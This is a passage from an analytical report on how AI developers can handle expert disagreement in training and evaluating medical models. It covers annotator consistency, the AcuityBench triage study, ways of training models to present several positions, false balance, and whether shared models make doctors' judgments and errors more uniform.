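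The cutoff has to allow for hard cases, on which even careful experts can be inconsistent. Pathologists changed their own diagnosis on 47% of borderline breast biopsies. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the near-identical pairs they rated. Comparing an expert's consistency with that of colleagues on the same kind of case would be fairer than setting one standard for all cases.

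Kraus and Kroll sort annotation tasks in a way that helps identify settled questions. In some tasks, annotators record things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, and disagreement is probably error. In others, they identify patterns that guidelines can define but that are sometimes ambiguous, or make judgments that depend on their own experience and beliefs. Expert work often mixes these types. A treatment plan contains both a dose calculation and a choice of treatment, so a developer could set a strict agreement cutoff for the calculation and none for the choice. Before using a question to test annotators, the developer should also confirm that experts from both schools give the same answer.

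Written reasons can help a reviewer find mistakes that an expert makes consistently. If a specialist prefers drugs because the patient has weak lungs, the reviewer can check the lung tests. If the results are normal, the specialist has made an error, and if they are poor, the dissent has a basis. Written reasons are less effective for detecting annotators who use chatbots, because a chatbot can write plausible reasons, so the reviewer may need to ask a follow-up question in a live conversation.

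A reviewer from the same school as the annotator can look for mistakes without penalising the annotator's approach. In the project with two schools, careful experts agree with their own school on every item, while the person who guesses on one item in ten agrees with their school 95% of the time. A 97% cutoff within each school would remove that person and keep the careful experts from both schools.

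The developer still has to decide what counts as a school of thought. Two people who dissent together may belong to the same school, but they may also both always pick the first answer or copy the same chatbot. Better evidence would be where the experts trained, which guidelines they follow and what reasons they give. If an expert is the only member of their school on the project, the developer would have to find a reviewer from that school elsewhere.

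## Emergency triage cases on which physicians split: how models answer and how they can be trained to set out several positions

A developer who keeps dissenting experts' judgments in the training data still has to decide how a model should answer a question on which experts disagree. That decision is hard in emergency triage because a person who describes a worrying symptom usually wants to know only how soon to see a doctor.

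*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 914 descriptions of medical problems from public datasets, including forum posts, chatbot conversations and messages to doctors. The four possible answers are levels of urgency: the patient can stay at home and watch the symptoms (A), make an appointment for the coming weeks (B), needs to see a doctor in the next day or two (C), or should go to the emergency department immediately (D). Twenty emergency physicians independently rated 667 of the cases, with five physicians per case. They could choose two neighbouring levels if they found both defensible.

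### What counted as a split

For each case, the researchers averaged the squared distance in levels between every pair of ratings, and they called the case ambiguous if the average was above 0.75. Suppose three physicians choose C and two choose D. Six of the ten pairs differ by one level, so the average is 0.6 and the case counts as consensus, even though the physicians disagree about whether the patient needs the emergency department. If four choose C and one chooses A, four pairs differ by two levels, so the average is 1.6 and the case counts as ambiguous.

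This rule put 217 cases in the ambiguous group, all with highest and lowest ratings at least two levels apart. In 70 of them, one physician would have kept the patient at home while another would have sent them to the emergency department immediately. The rule finds large disagreements well, but one physician's mistake can trigger it.

### How twelve models answered

Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each case five times by choosing a letter. On cases with one clear label, a model's most common answer was right 53% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

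For the ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the spread of each model's five answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. The Wasserstein distance (how far, in triage levels, the answers would have to move to match the ratings) ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The researchers conclude that no model closely matched the physicians and that the models' answers were generally more concentrated.

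Five answers can't reproduce a distribution exactly, so it isn't obvious what a good score would be. Suppose one physician chooses A, one B, two C and one D. The table shows the expected distance from this kind of panel for three sets of answers.

| Answers | Average distance in levels |
|---|---|
| C every time | 0.80 |
| Five random draws from the panel's own shares | 0.43 |
| A second panel of five, if both panels are random draws from a profession with these shares | 0.62 |

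The models' actual scores are closest to the score of a model that always gives the same middle answer, which supports the researchers' conclusion. But a second panel of physicians wouldn't score zero either, so less of the gap is due to the models than it seems. Physicians also split in other ways on real cases, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The choice of cases probably widens the gap further. Linzmayer and colleagues picked these 217 cases because the first panel disagreed strongly, and some of that disagreement must have been chance. A second panel would probably agree somewhat more, so its ratings would be more concentrated. If five new physicians rated the same cases, their ratings would show how much of the gap remains.

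Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the distance to 0.74. Part of this improvement must come from having up to fifteen answers per case instead of five. Even so, in 91% of cases more than half the pooled answers gave the same level, and the pooled answers averaged about a third of a level more urgent than the physicians' ratings.

The researchers also replaced one physician at a time with a model's most common answer. This changed the panel's median in 32% to 39% of substitutions, depending on the model, and every model raised the panel's agreement at least slightly. The researchers treat higher agreement as better, which seems doubtful here because the panels were selected for low agreement. A sixth physician would probably have raised it too, as would a model that always chose a middle level.

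### Agreement on the question but not on the answer

In a separate test, GPT-5.4 received the physicians' ratings for each case, described the issue on which the answer depended, and chose a single level. Its choice differed from its earlier answer in 70 of the 217 cases. Some of those changes might have happened without the ratings, because the prompt and sampling settings also differed.

An emergency physician from outside the panel then reviewed 20 of the cases in which GPT-5.4 had changed its answer and the panel's ratings ranged from A to D. The reviewer first chose a level and wrote down the source of uncertainty, then rated GPT-5.4's description without knowing where it came from. The average rating was 4.75 out of 5, and none was below 4. But the reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4's level in only 10 of the 20 cases and with the panel's median in six.

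One case concerned possible contact with a bat, which can carry rabies. For both the reviewer and GPT-5.4, the decision depended on whether the bat could have touched the person's skin, but the reviewer would have let the person stay at home, while GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department. In another case, a person had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. Both raised the question of whether the pupils had been unequal before the injury, but the reviewer chose the emergency department and GPT-5.4 chose home.

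With 20 cases and one reviewer, the results are uncertain. The true rate of agreement on the triage level could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. A fluent description that mentions several missing facts may also easily get a high rating, so it would help to have the reviewer rate other physicians' descriptions in the same way.

Still, the result suggests that it is a mistake to keep only a single letter from a case like this. The reviewer rejected half of GPT-5.4's letters but found all of its descriptions useful. Most of the descriptions named a missing fact, such as whether a patient with something stuck in the throat could swallow saliva. The physicians who graded HealthBench also disagreed because of missing information, so many of these triage disagreements may come more from incomplete messages than from different schools of medicine.

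### Script concordance tests

Medical educators already have a test for questions on which experts disagree. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes script concordance tests, in which each item presents a short case and a hypothesis, such as a blood clot in the lung. The test-taker is then given a new fact, for example that the patient has just come off a long flight, and rates how it affects the hypothesis, typically from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

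A panel of experts answers the same items, and the credit for an answer depends on how many of them chose it:

credit = experts who chose this answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, those answers score 1, 0.5 and 0.17. An answer that no expert chose scores 0.

Minority answers earn partial credit under this scoring, but always giving the most popular answer still earns the highest score, 1. An expert drawn at random from a profession with this split would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77. If the credits were used as a training reward, they would do little to preserve minority answers. The gap between the two leading answers is 0.5, so at β = 0.1 a policy that started with even odds between them would end up favouring the majority's answer by about 148 to one.

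McCoy and colleagues (2025) used these tests to compare language models with doctors. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 items from ten medical datasets, with results for 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The published version tested ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4o and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The reasoning models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

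Models tuned for reasoning chose the ends of the scale too often, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. Some of these extreme answers may instead reflect a different use of the scale. In the example above, a model that correctly rates the flight as evidence for a clot but answers +2 instead of +1 scores 0.17. Rescaling each model's answers before scoring would show how much of the gap comes from differences in how models use the scale.

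All of these models are now more than a year old. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the 750 items as one of its 30 medical benchmarks and tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Its main rankings combine many benchmarks, so they don't show whether newer models have caught up with attending physicians on this one. The AcuityBench results from April 2026 suggest that models are still overconfident on contested cases, though the task is different.

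### Three aims

"Reflecting disagreement" can mean several things, and they call for different training.

A model can set out every defensible position in one answer. For the patient whose ten specialists split six to four, it would describe the operation and the drugs, and explain what the choice between them depends on. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views people consider acceptable in public debate.

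A model can also give one position per answer, so that across many answers each position appears about as often as experts hold it. It would recommend the operation in about 60% of its answers and the drugs in about 40%. This is called distributional pluralism, and AcuityBench measures it by comparing models with physicians.

A model can instead adopt whichever position the user requests, which is called steerable pluralism. A surgeon preparing for a case conference could ask for the best argument for drugs and get one that a colleague who prescribes them would recognise as their own.

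An answer that sets out both positions usually serves a patient best. If a model instead gave each position as often as physicians chose it, two identical patients could get different plans by chance, and neither would learn that the other plan existed. Matching the physicians' split in this way is more useful for simulating a panel, for example to find out which exam questions would divide examiners.

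*St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* tested three older models on questions from an international treatment conference. The models agreed with the expert panel on 60% to 64% of questions, and typically gave the same answer at least 80% of the time when asked again. The researchers count this consistency as a strength, which it is on settled questions. But where the panel split, users of a model that repeats one answer won't learn from it that the experts disagreed.

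### Training a model to include several positions

The most direct method is to write demonstrations that contain the disagreement. Several experts work on a case separately, and an editor merges their work into one target answer. For the specialists' patient, the editor could write that both plans are defensible, give the agreed rates of cure and injury, and explain how the choice depends on the patient's priorities.

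Including both plans in every demonstration protects the minority plan better than collecting ten separate demonstrations that each support one plan. With separate demonstrations, later training can turn a 60/40 split into 98/2, and users hardly ever see the minority plan. Training can't remove that plan just by favoring one kind of answer if all the answers mention it. However, if 60% of the developer's judges prefer a decisive one-sided answer, the same amplification will train the two-sided answers away.

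Merging is also expensive, so a developer might use a language model as the editor, but there is reason to check its work. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, on five levels, in 1,200 clinical documents and tested how well three models kept them when processing the text. The models often preserved the original wording of uncertainty less than half the time. If one expert writes "possible pneumonia" and the merged answer says "pneumonia", a model trained on that answer learns to be more confident than the expert was.

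Rubrics can reward the same kind of answer without requiring a complete example. Suppose a rubric for the specialists' patient gives 3 points for each of the two plans the answer presents as defensible, 4 for saying what would decide between them, and 4 for a recommendation or a clear next step, for a maximum of 14. It also subtracts 2 points for each option that no specialist supports.

| Answer | Score | Score without the penalty |
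|---|---|---|
| Recommends plan A and doesn't mention plan B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lists ten treatments, including A and B, and stops | −0.71 | 0.43 |
| Presents both plans and what decides between them, but gives no next step | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Presents both plans, what decides between them and a next step | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a rubric adds points for correct items but takes none off for extra ones, an indiscriminate list scores almost as well as a sound one-sided recommendation. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd makes this criticism of medical benchmarks that score this way.

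The criterion about what decides between the plans may be the most valuable, because experts who would choose differently can still agree on whether an answer meets it. The AcuityBench reviewer's ratings suggest this, though they come from one person. The criterion also has to be specific, such as "asks whether the patient can swallow liquids", because "says that more information is needed" would reward almost any cautious answer.

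A developer shouldn't apply these criteria to every prompt. When specialists agree, the rubric should give no points for offering alternatives and deduct points for presenting a rejected treatment as defensible. The model then has to learn to tell settled cases from contested ones, so its training examples must include both.

Another approach, *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), combines a large general model with several small ones, each fine-tuned on text from a different community. Each small model comments on the question. To cover several views, the large model summarises the comments in one answer. To take a requested position, it picks the comment that best fits that position. To match a distribution of answers, it calculates its answer probabilities once for each comment and averages them, using weights the developer chooses for each community.

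For a hospital, a developer could train one small model on surgeons' case notes and another on physicians'. If a third group were missing, the developer could add a model for it without retraining the others. Feng and colleagues report gains on all three aims, but their communities differed in politics and culture, not professional training. Surgeons and physicians share most of their knowledge, so their models might write nearly identical comments. The large model also writes the final summary and could tone down a comment in it, as the models in Du and colleagues' test changed expressions of uncertainty.

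### Training a model to follow a distribution or a person

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) addresses the other two aims with one method. Developers continue training a model on many tasks that have more than one valid answer. In each task, the model sees a description and a series of answers from the same source, and learns to predict the next answer. If the answers come from one physician, it should learn to continue as that physician would. With answers from a mixed panel, it should give each triage level a probability close to the share of panel members who chose it.

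The researchers compared each newly trained model with its pretrained version, which has only learned to predict text, and with the ordinary instruction-tuned version that people use as an assistant. They tested the models on tasks from data sources that the new training hadn't used.

*Spectrum Tuning* reports that its new version of the model had a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks and tied in the other. Accuracy changed less. It was about the same in ten comparisons, better in three and worse in two. The new version had the best-calibrated probabilities of the three versions in nine of the 15 comparisons. On free-text tasks, it matched the pretrained model in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one.

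The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their pretrained versions in all ten comparisons. Pretrained models therefore seem able to represent a spread of answers, and ordinary post-training weakens that ability. The new method may work largely by avoiding that loss.

A developer could test this on triage by showing each version 20 of one physician's ratings and asking it to predict the next. The AcuityBench physicians rated an average of about 170 cases each, enough for a small trial. If predictions are better when the examples come from the same physician rather than a colleague, the physicians have stable habits that the model can follow. If not, much of the disagreement between physicians is probably noise.

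### Measuring whether an answer covers the positions

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of known positions that an answer mentions. An answer that recommends only the operation covers one of two plans, or 50%. If each plan is weighted by the number of specialists who support it, the same answer covers 60%. The unweighted measure counts a lone dissenter's position as much as the one everyone else holds, while with weighting, an answer that omits the dissenter's position loses very little. An evaluation can report both figures.

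Measuring coverage alone rewards long lists, so it should be paired with precision, the share of options in the answer that at least one expert supports. The list of ten treatments has 100% coverage but 20% precision.

Feng and colleagues measured coverage by using a language model to check whether sentences in an answer implied each of a set of values. This is quick, but "some doctors prefer drugs" would probably count as covering plan B even though it gives no reason to choose that plan. A stricter test is to ask the four specialists who favour drugs whether the answer presents their case as they would. The same test works when a model has been asked to take a position.

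Some tests accept more than one answer. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared several models with the 2025 St. Gallen panel on breast cancer. The models' first choices matched the panel's on 54% to 64% of questions. Agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when the researchers accepted either of the panel's top two options and excluded questions with only two options. Some of the rise is automatic, since a random pick on a three-option question falls in the top two 67% of the time. The rise still suggests that many mismatches were between the panel's leading options, where both answers may be defensible.

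When answers have an order, a measure that compares their distributions has to take that order into account. Linzmayer and colleagues used both the Wasserstein distance, which does this, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the triage levels as unrelated labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models closest to the physicians on the Jensen-Shannon divergence but the furthest from them on the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the better choice for triage because confusing "stay at home" with "go to the emergency department" is much worse than confusing two neighbouring levels.

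### False balance

A model trained to present several positions may do so even when there is only one. In a small test of this in AcuityBench, Linzmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 40 cases on which the physicians had agreed completely, half of them emergencies and half suitable for monitoring at home. Each case came with a false set of ratings copied from an ambiguous case. The model still chose the right level for 18 of the 20 mild cases, but for only 14 of the 20 emergencies. Of the other six emergencies, it rated five as needing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and one as suitable for monitoring at home.

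The researchers reasonably see this as evidence that GPT-5.4 relies mainly on the case itself. They don't report its results on the same 40 cases without the false ratings, so it may have made some of these mistakes anyway. But if the false ratings caused even half the errors on emergencies, invented disagreement is dangerous. A model that has learned to predict disagreement could generate false ratings itself.

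The best protection against false balance is to base each two-sided training answer on a recorded disagreement among physicians, and to include many settled cases with one-sided answers. The space given to each position also matters, because an answer that spends half its length on a plan favoured by one specialist in ten overstates support for that plan.

Exact percentages can also mislead when the panel is small. If one of five physicians dissents, the share of all physicians who agree with the dissenter could plausibly be from under 1% to about 72%, so "some physicians would send you in" is a more accurate summary than "20% of physicians would".

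### Evasive answers and urgent ones

Setting out positions can also be a way of avoiding a decision. A patient who reads that some doctors would operate and others wouldn't may still not know what to do. A developer can make this less likely by requiring a recommendation, or at least a next step, as in the rubric above. The developer could also ask patients who have read the answer what they would do next, and count the answer as a failure if they can't say, however many positions it covers.

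Models may also be weakest at listing possibilities when patients most need them to. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports on a study of 21 models, which were getting better at diagnosis with full clinical information but still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking. A model that sets out two positions may therefore have left out the most important one.

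The objection is strongest in an emergency, when a person needs one instruction. Prose can easily obscure that instruction. In AcuityBench, all 12 models understated the urgency of clear cases more often when they answered in ordinary prose than when they chose a letter. The rate rose from 7% to about 25% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 2.5% to 16.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In emergencies, the prose answers commonly opened with milder advice, such as contacting a doctor, and mentioned the signs that call for emergency care only later.

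A language model judged how urgent each prose answer was, and people disagreed with it about as often as they disagreed with one another. Nobody asked the models for several positions, so the test doesn't measure the effect of doing so. But an answer that also reports what other physicians would advise could make the instruction even harder to find.

So the model should give the instruction first and mention the disagreement afterwards or not at all. Developers can't choose the instruction by counting votes alone, because the share of physicians who choose the emergency department isn't the probability of an emergency. If two of five physicians choose it, all five might still put the risk at 5% and differ only in how much risk they think justifies sending a patient there. The developer therefore has to choose that threshold and state it.

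The model can often avoid choosing between positions by asking about the point on which the physicians split. Someone with food stuck in the throat, for example, can say at once whether they can swallow water. For many patients, the answer would let the model give one clear instruction instead of two defensible positions, and asking would be faster than explaining why doctors disagree. When the patient can't answer, as with a small child or an injury nobody saw, the model has to use the threshold. It can still pass the full range of opinion to the next physician, who has more use for it because they can examine the patient.

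## Second opinions from the same model: does professional judgment become uniform?

A patient who doubts one doctor's advice can ask another. The second opinion is useful because the second doctor might reach a different answer. If both doctors follow the same model's advice, the patient gets the same opinion from each.

Suppose three doctors each misdiagnose 20% of cases, independently of one another. Their majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases. If all three start following a model that errs in 12% of cases, each doctor's error rate falls from 20% to 12%, but the majority's rises from 10.4% to 12%. A second opinion can no longer catch errors, because the second doctor is wrong whenever the first is.

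Partial reliance does less damage. If each doctor follows the model on a random half of cases and judges the rest alone, each errs 16% of the time and their majority vote is wrong 10.2% of the time, about the same as without the model. The model helps most when its answer counts as a separate vote. Combined with the votes of two doctors who haven't seen it, the majority is wrong 7.8% of the time. All these figures optimistically assume that the doctors' own errors are independent of the model's.

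When specialists rely on the same model, a patient with a contested case is also less likely to hear both options. If specialists split 60/40 between plans A and B, a patient who asks two of them hears both plans 48% of the time. If each specialist instead passes on an answer from a model that recommends plan A 98.3% of the time, that falls to about 3%.

### Two employers with one ranking

Independent judgments can be valuable even when they aren't combined by a vote. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm can see the candidates' true values. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the candidate it ranks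 highest among those still available, and candidates always accept.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms does better by using, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms use it, they hire worse people in total than if both had used recruiters. The proof assumes that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that a firm that hires second does better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking.

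For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0. The probability that a recruiter produces a given ranking halves with each pair in the wrong order. The first firm's hire is then worth 1.43 on average. The second firm's hire is worth 1.05 if it uses its own recruiter, but 1.00 if it takes the next name on the first firm's list. If both firms instead use a slightly more accurate algorithm (each wrong pair multiplies the probability by 0.46 rather than 0.5), the first hire is worth 1.47 and the second 1.00. The total is 2.47, down from 2.48 with separate recruiters. Neither firm goes back to its recruiter, because its own average across hiring first and second would fall from 1.24 to 1.23.

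The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The hiring model fits two funders choosing from the same research proposals better than it fits two doctors. Two doctors can both prescribe the same drug, so if their shared AI model gives the right answer, both patients benefit. Sharing the AI model does harm only when its answer is wrong, or when a patient would have wanted to hear about the alternative.

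### People whom every decision-maker fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at sharing from the side of the person being judged, such as an applicant whom every employer rejects. Their measure is:

share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' failure rates

The denominator is the share expected if failures were independent, so a ratio of 1 means there are no more shared failures than independence would produce. If three independent doctors each err on 20% of patients, all three fail the same patient 0.8% of the time, and the ratio is 1. If all three follow the model, which errs on 12% of patients, they all fail the same 12% instead of the expected 0.17%, and the ratio is about 69.

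The basic measure assumes that each person meets every decision-maker once. It also requires a definition of failure, which nobody can give when a diagnosis is contested and no test can settle it.

A high ratio doesn't prove that sharing caused the failures. Suppose nobody errs on half of all cases, while each doctor independently errs 40% of the time on the other half. Each doctor then errs on 20% of cases overall, but all three err together on 3.2%, which gives a ratio of 4 although they share nothing. Real cases also vary in difficulty. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an evaluation of a diagnostic product, five AI systems all missed the reference diagnosis in 8 of 150 cases, and every physician also missed it in seven of those eight.

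To isolate the effect of sharing training data, Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of small models either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but models trained on the same records were usually more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on a shared pretrained model.

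### How similar the models' answers are

The broadest evidence of similarity between models comes from everyday writing, which is far from professional practice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They converted each answer to a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. A single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

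Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request score as similar on this measure even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But neither study collected answers from people, so neither shows whether people's answers would be more varied.

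Multiple-choice questions give firmer evidence, because they show whether models make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak models in the vote explain part of this gap, but a majority of 15 independent models would have been right 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a lawyer polling the models could not have known which one.

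Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a model should at least choose one from a different developer, since *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* found that models from different families agreed less than models from the same family on questions about HIV treatment.

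Agreement between models can also be misleading on questions of values. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* tested three models on 44 cases on matters such as consent and confidentiality. The models agreed with one another almost as much as the physicians on a panel did (kappa 0.73 versus 0.77), but their agreement with the panel's consensus was only 0 to 0.32. A doctor who consulted all three could get matching answers that most of the panel would reject.

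### When the model follows the doctor

Doctors also influence models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, first with the case alone and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps added. They told the models to do their own analysis. The model and the clinician shared at least three diagnoses in 65.8% of runs without the clinician's list and in 93.5% with it.

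An expert's list raised the share of runs in which the model included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of this gain was copying. Lists that omitted the correct diagnosis lowered that share by 5.4 points, with effects ranging from a 29.8-point drop for GPT-4o to almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro.

This kind of influence wouldn't make doctors' judgments uniform. Two doctors who started with different diagnoses could each get a model's support and disagree more confidently. But the influence undermines the model as a second opinion, and a doctor may not notice, because the model's repetition of their diagnosis looks like independent reasoning. Doctors can avoid the problem by asking the model before telling it their diagnosis.

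One of Lopez and colleagues' safeguards has a drawback in contested cases. They ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. This filter cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it would also remove plan B if the model recommended it in 40% of runs.

### Groups of physicians and models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 responses from physicians to 2,133 written cases with those of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians worked without seeing the models' answers. As in the Google skin project, a diagnosis counted for less the lower it was ranked. The researchers also weighted each model, and physicians as a group, by past accuracy.

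Two models were more likely to agree than a model and a physician, especially when both were wrong. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in about a third of those cases, and groups of five physicians in 55% to 65%. Groups of physicians and models therefore did better than physicians or models alone, even though the five models combined outscored 85% of individual physicians. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

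These models are now old, and newer ones may miss fewer of the diagnoses a physician would catch. Each case had a vetted answer, so the study covers errors, not contested cases. The main lesson is probably that the order of work matters. Physicians could correct the models because they hadn't seen the models' answers, and much of that benefit could disappear in a clinic where everyone opens the chatbot first.

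### Does AI make professionals' errors more alike?

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest trial evidence, from two preregistered experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital. The trainees classified lung nodules on CT scans as benign or malignant. The correct diagnoses were already known from surgery or three years of follow-up. An AI estimated the probability of cancer and was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

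In the first experiment, He and colleagues randomly assigned trainees to have the AI during a short training workshop, the test, both or neither. They then simulated majority votes by panels of three and calculated how accurate those panels would have been if members had made errors independently.

| AI available | Individual accuracy | Panel of three | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
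| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During the test only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The trainees' errors were already correlated without AI, presumably because the same scans misled many of them. Their panels achieved only about a third of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. With AI during the test, panels achieved about three-quarters. Sharing a tool therefore made the trainees' remaining errors less correlated, the opposite of what the three-doctor example predicts.

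The trainees didn't simply follow the AI. Those who had it only during the test disagreed with it on 23% of the scans it got right and 67% of those it got wrong. If everyone had copied it, every individual and panel would have scored 83.3%, but panels of trainees who had the AI throughout scored higher.

AI in training made individuals more accurate, but it also slightly widened the gap between their panels and independent panels, from 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points. In the second experiment, trainees used the AI for the first 15 scans and worked alone on the rest. They stayed more accurate than the control group, and their panels came closer to independence.

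It is unclear how far this applies to experts using language models. The trainees were novices with a financial incentive to be accurate, they could always see the scan, and they knew the AI made mistakes. A chatbot that writes a finished treatment plan makes copying much easier. Every scan in the experiments also had a right answer, so we can't tell from them whether specialists who legitimately disagree would converge.

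In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. After seeing it, they corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their initial errors and occasionally abandoned a correct diagnosis. A hospital that used this order would have a record of each doctor's unaided diagnosis.

### What patients gain from more uniform care

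Much of the variation between professionals doesn't help patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave clinicians difficult cases with 14 to 16 possible treatments each. Clinicians working without AI chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, and a panel of five sepsis experts considered only 47.1% of their choices optimal, though some of the others may have been defensible.

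AI can reduce variation by raising weaker doctors to the level of stronger ones. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, junior specialists' share of correct treatment decisions rose from 66.7% to 83.3% with a model's help, and nonspecialists' rose from 60.0% to 84.6%. Expert specialists showed no clear gain. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study in which 101 attending physicians performed better on consultation cases with AI than with conventional resources. Where doctors lag behind the evidence, their judgments become more alike partly because more of them are right.

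The benefits in everyday care are less certain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians with an AI adviser made 12.7% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians. But *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, found no significant reduction in treatment failure within 14 days (2.2% with the model and 2.0% without it; adjusted odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

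Courts have an even stronger reason to want consistency, because two people whose cases have the same facts should get the same ruling from any judge. But none of these studies involved judges. Uniform rulings might also have a drawback, since conflicting decisions in lower courts can show a higher court that the law is unclear.

### Three causes of uniformity

Professionals who use AI could become more alike for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

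The first cause is that developers reduce experts' votes to consensus labels, which can make even separately built models agree. If two developers each hire three specialists from a profession that splits 60/40 and keep the majority verdict, they record the same verdict 54% of the time. With panels of twenty-five, they do so 74% of the time, so larger panels make their models more alike. The medical ethics study shows that labels can have this effect. After its researchers adjusted the three models to match the physicians' consensus, the models' agreement with it rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. But the researchers didn't adjust other copies to individual physicians' answers, so the study can't show how much disagreement the consensus removed. Experiments that compare otherwise identical models trained on majority labels and on all votes, as with the European court's rulings, do isolate this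 cause.

The second is training that narrows a model's answers, whatever the labels. To detect it, researchers have to compare the same model before and after a stage of training, as the fine-tuning studies did. Jiang and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't distinguish narrowing from shared training data, and they say the causes are unclear. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts increased the variety of answers, so at least some of the missing alternatives must have survived training.

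The third is that many people use few models. The experiments by He and colleagues come closest to isolating this because they randomised who had the tool, but everyone who had one had the same one. A fuller trial would assign doctors no model, one common model or several different ones. If doctors using different models agreed as much as doctors sharing one, more developers in the market wouldn't make judgment less uniform.

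Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, devised cases that would suit such a trial. They asked six models, in five separate sessions each, about four hospital decisions with no single correct answer, such as whether to give a transfusion at a borderline blood count. The repeated sessions show how much each model's own answers vary, and doctors could answer the same questions with and without a model's help.

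### When users supply the next labels

Experts who use a model may also label the data that trains its successor. This could create a loop in which the model influences the experts and their labels make the next model more certain. The loop is largely conjecture, but a simple calculation shows what it would depend on.

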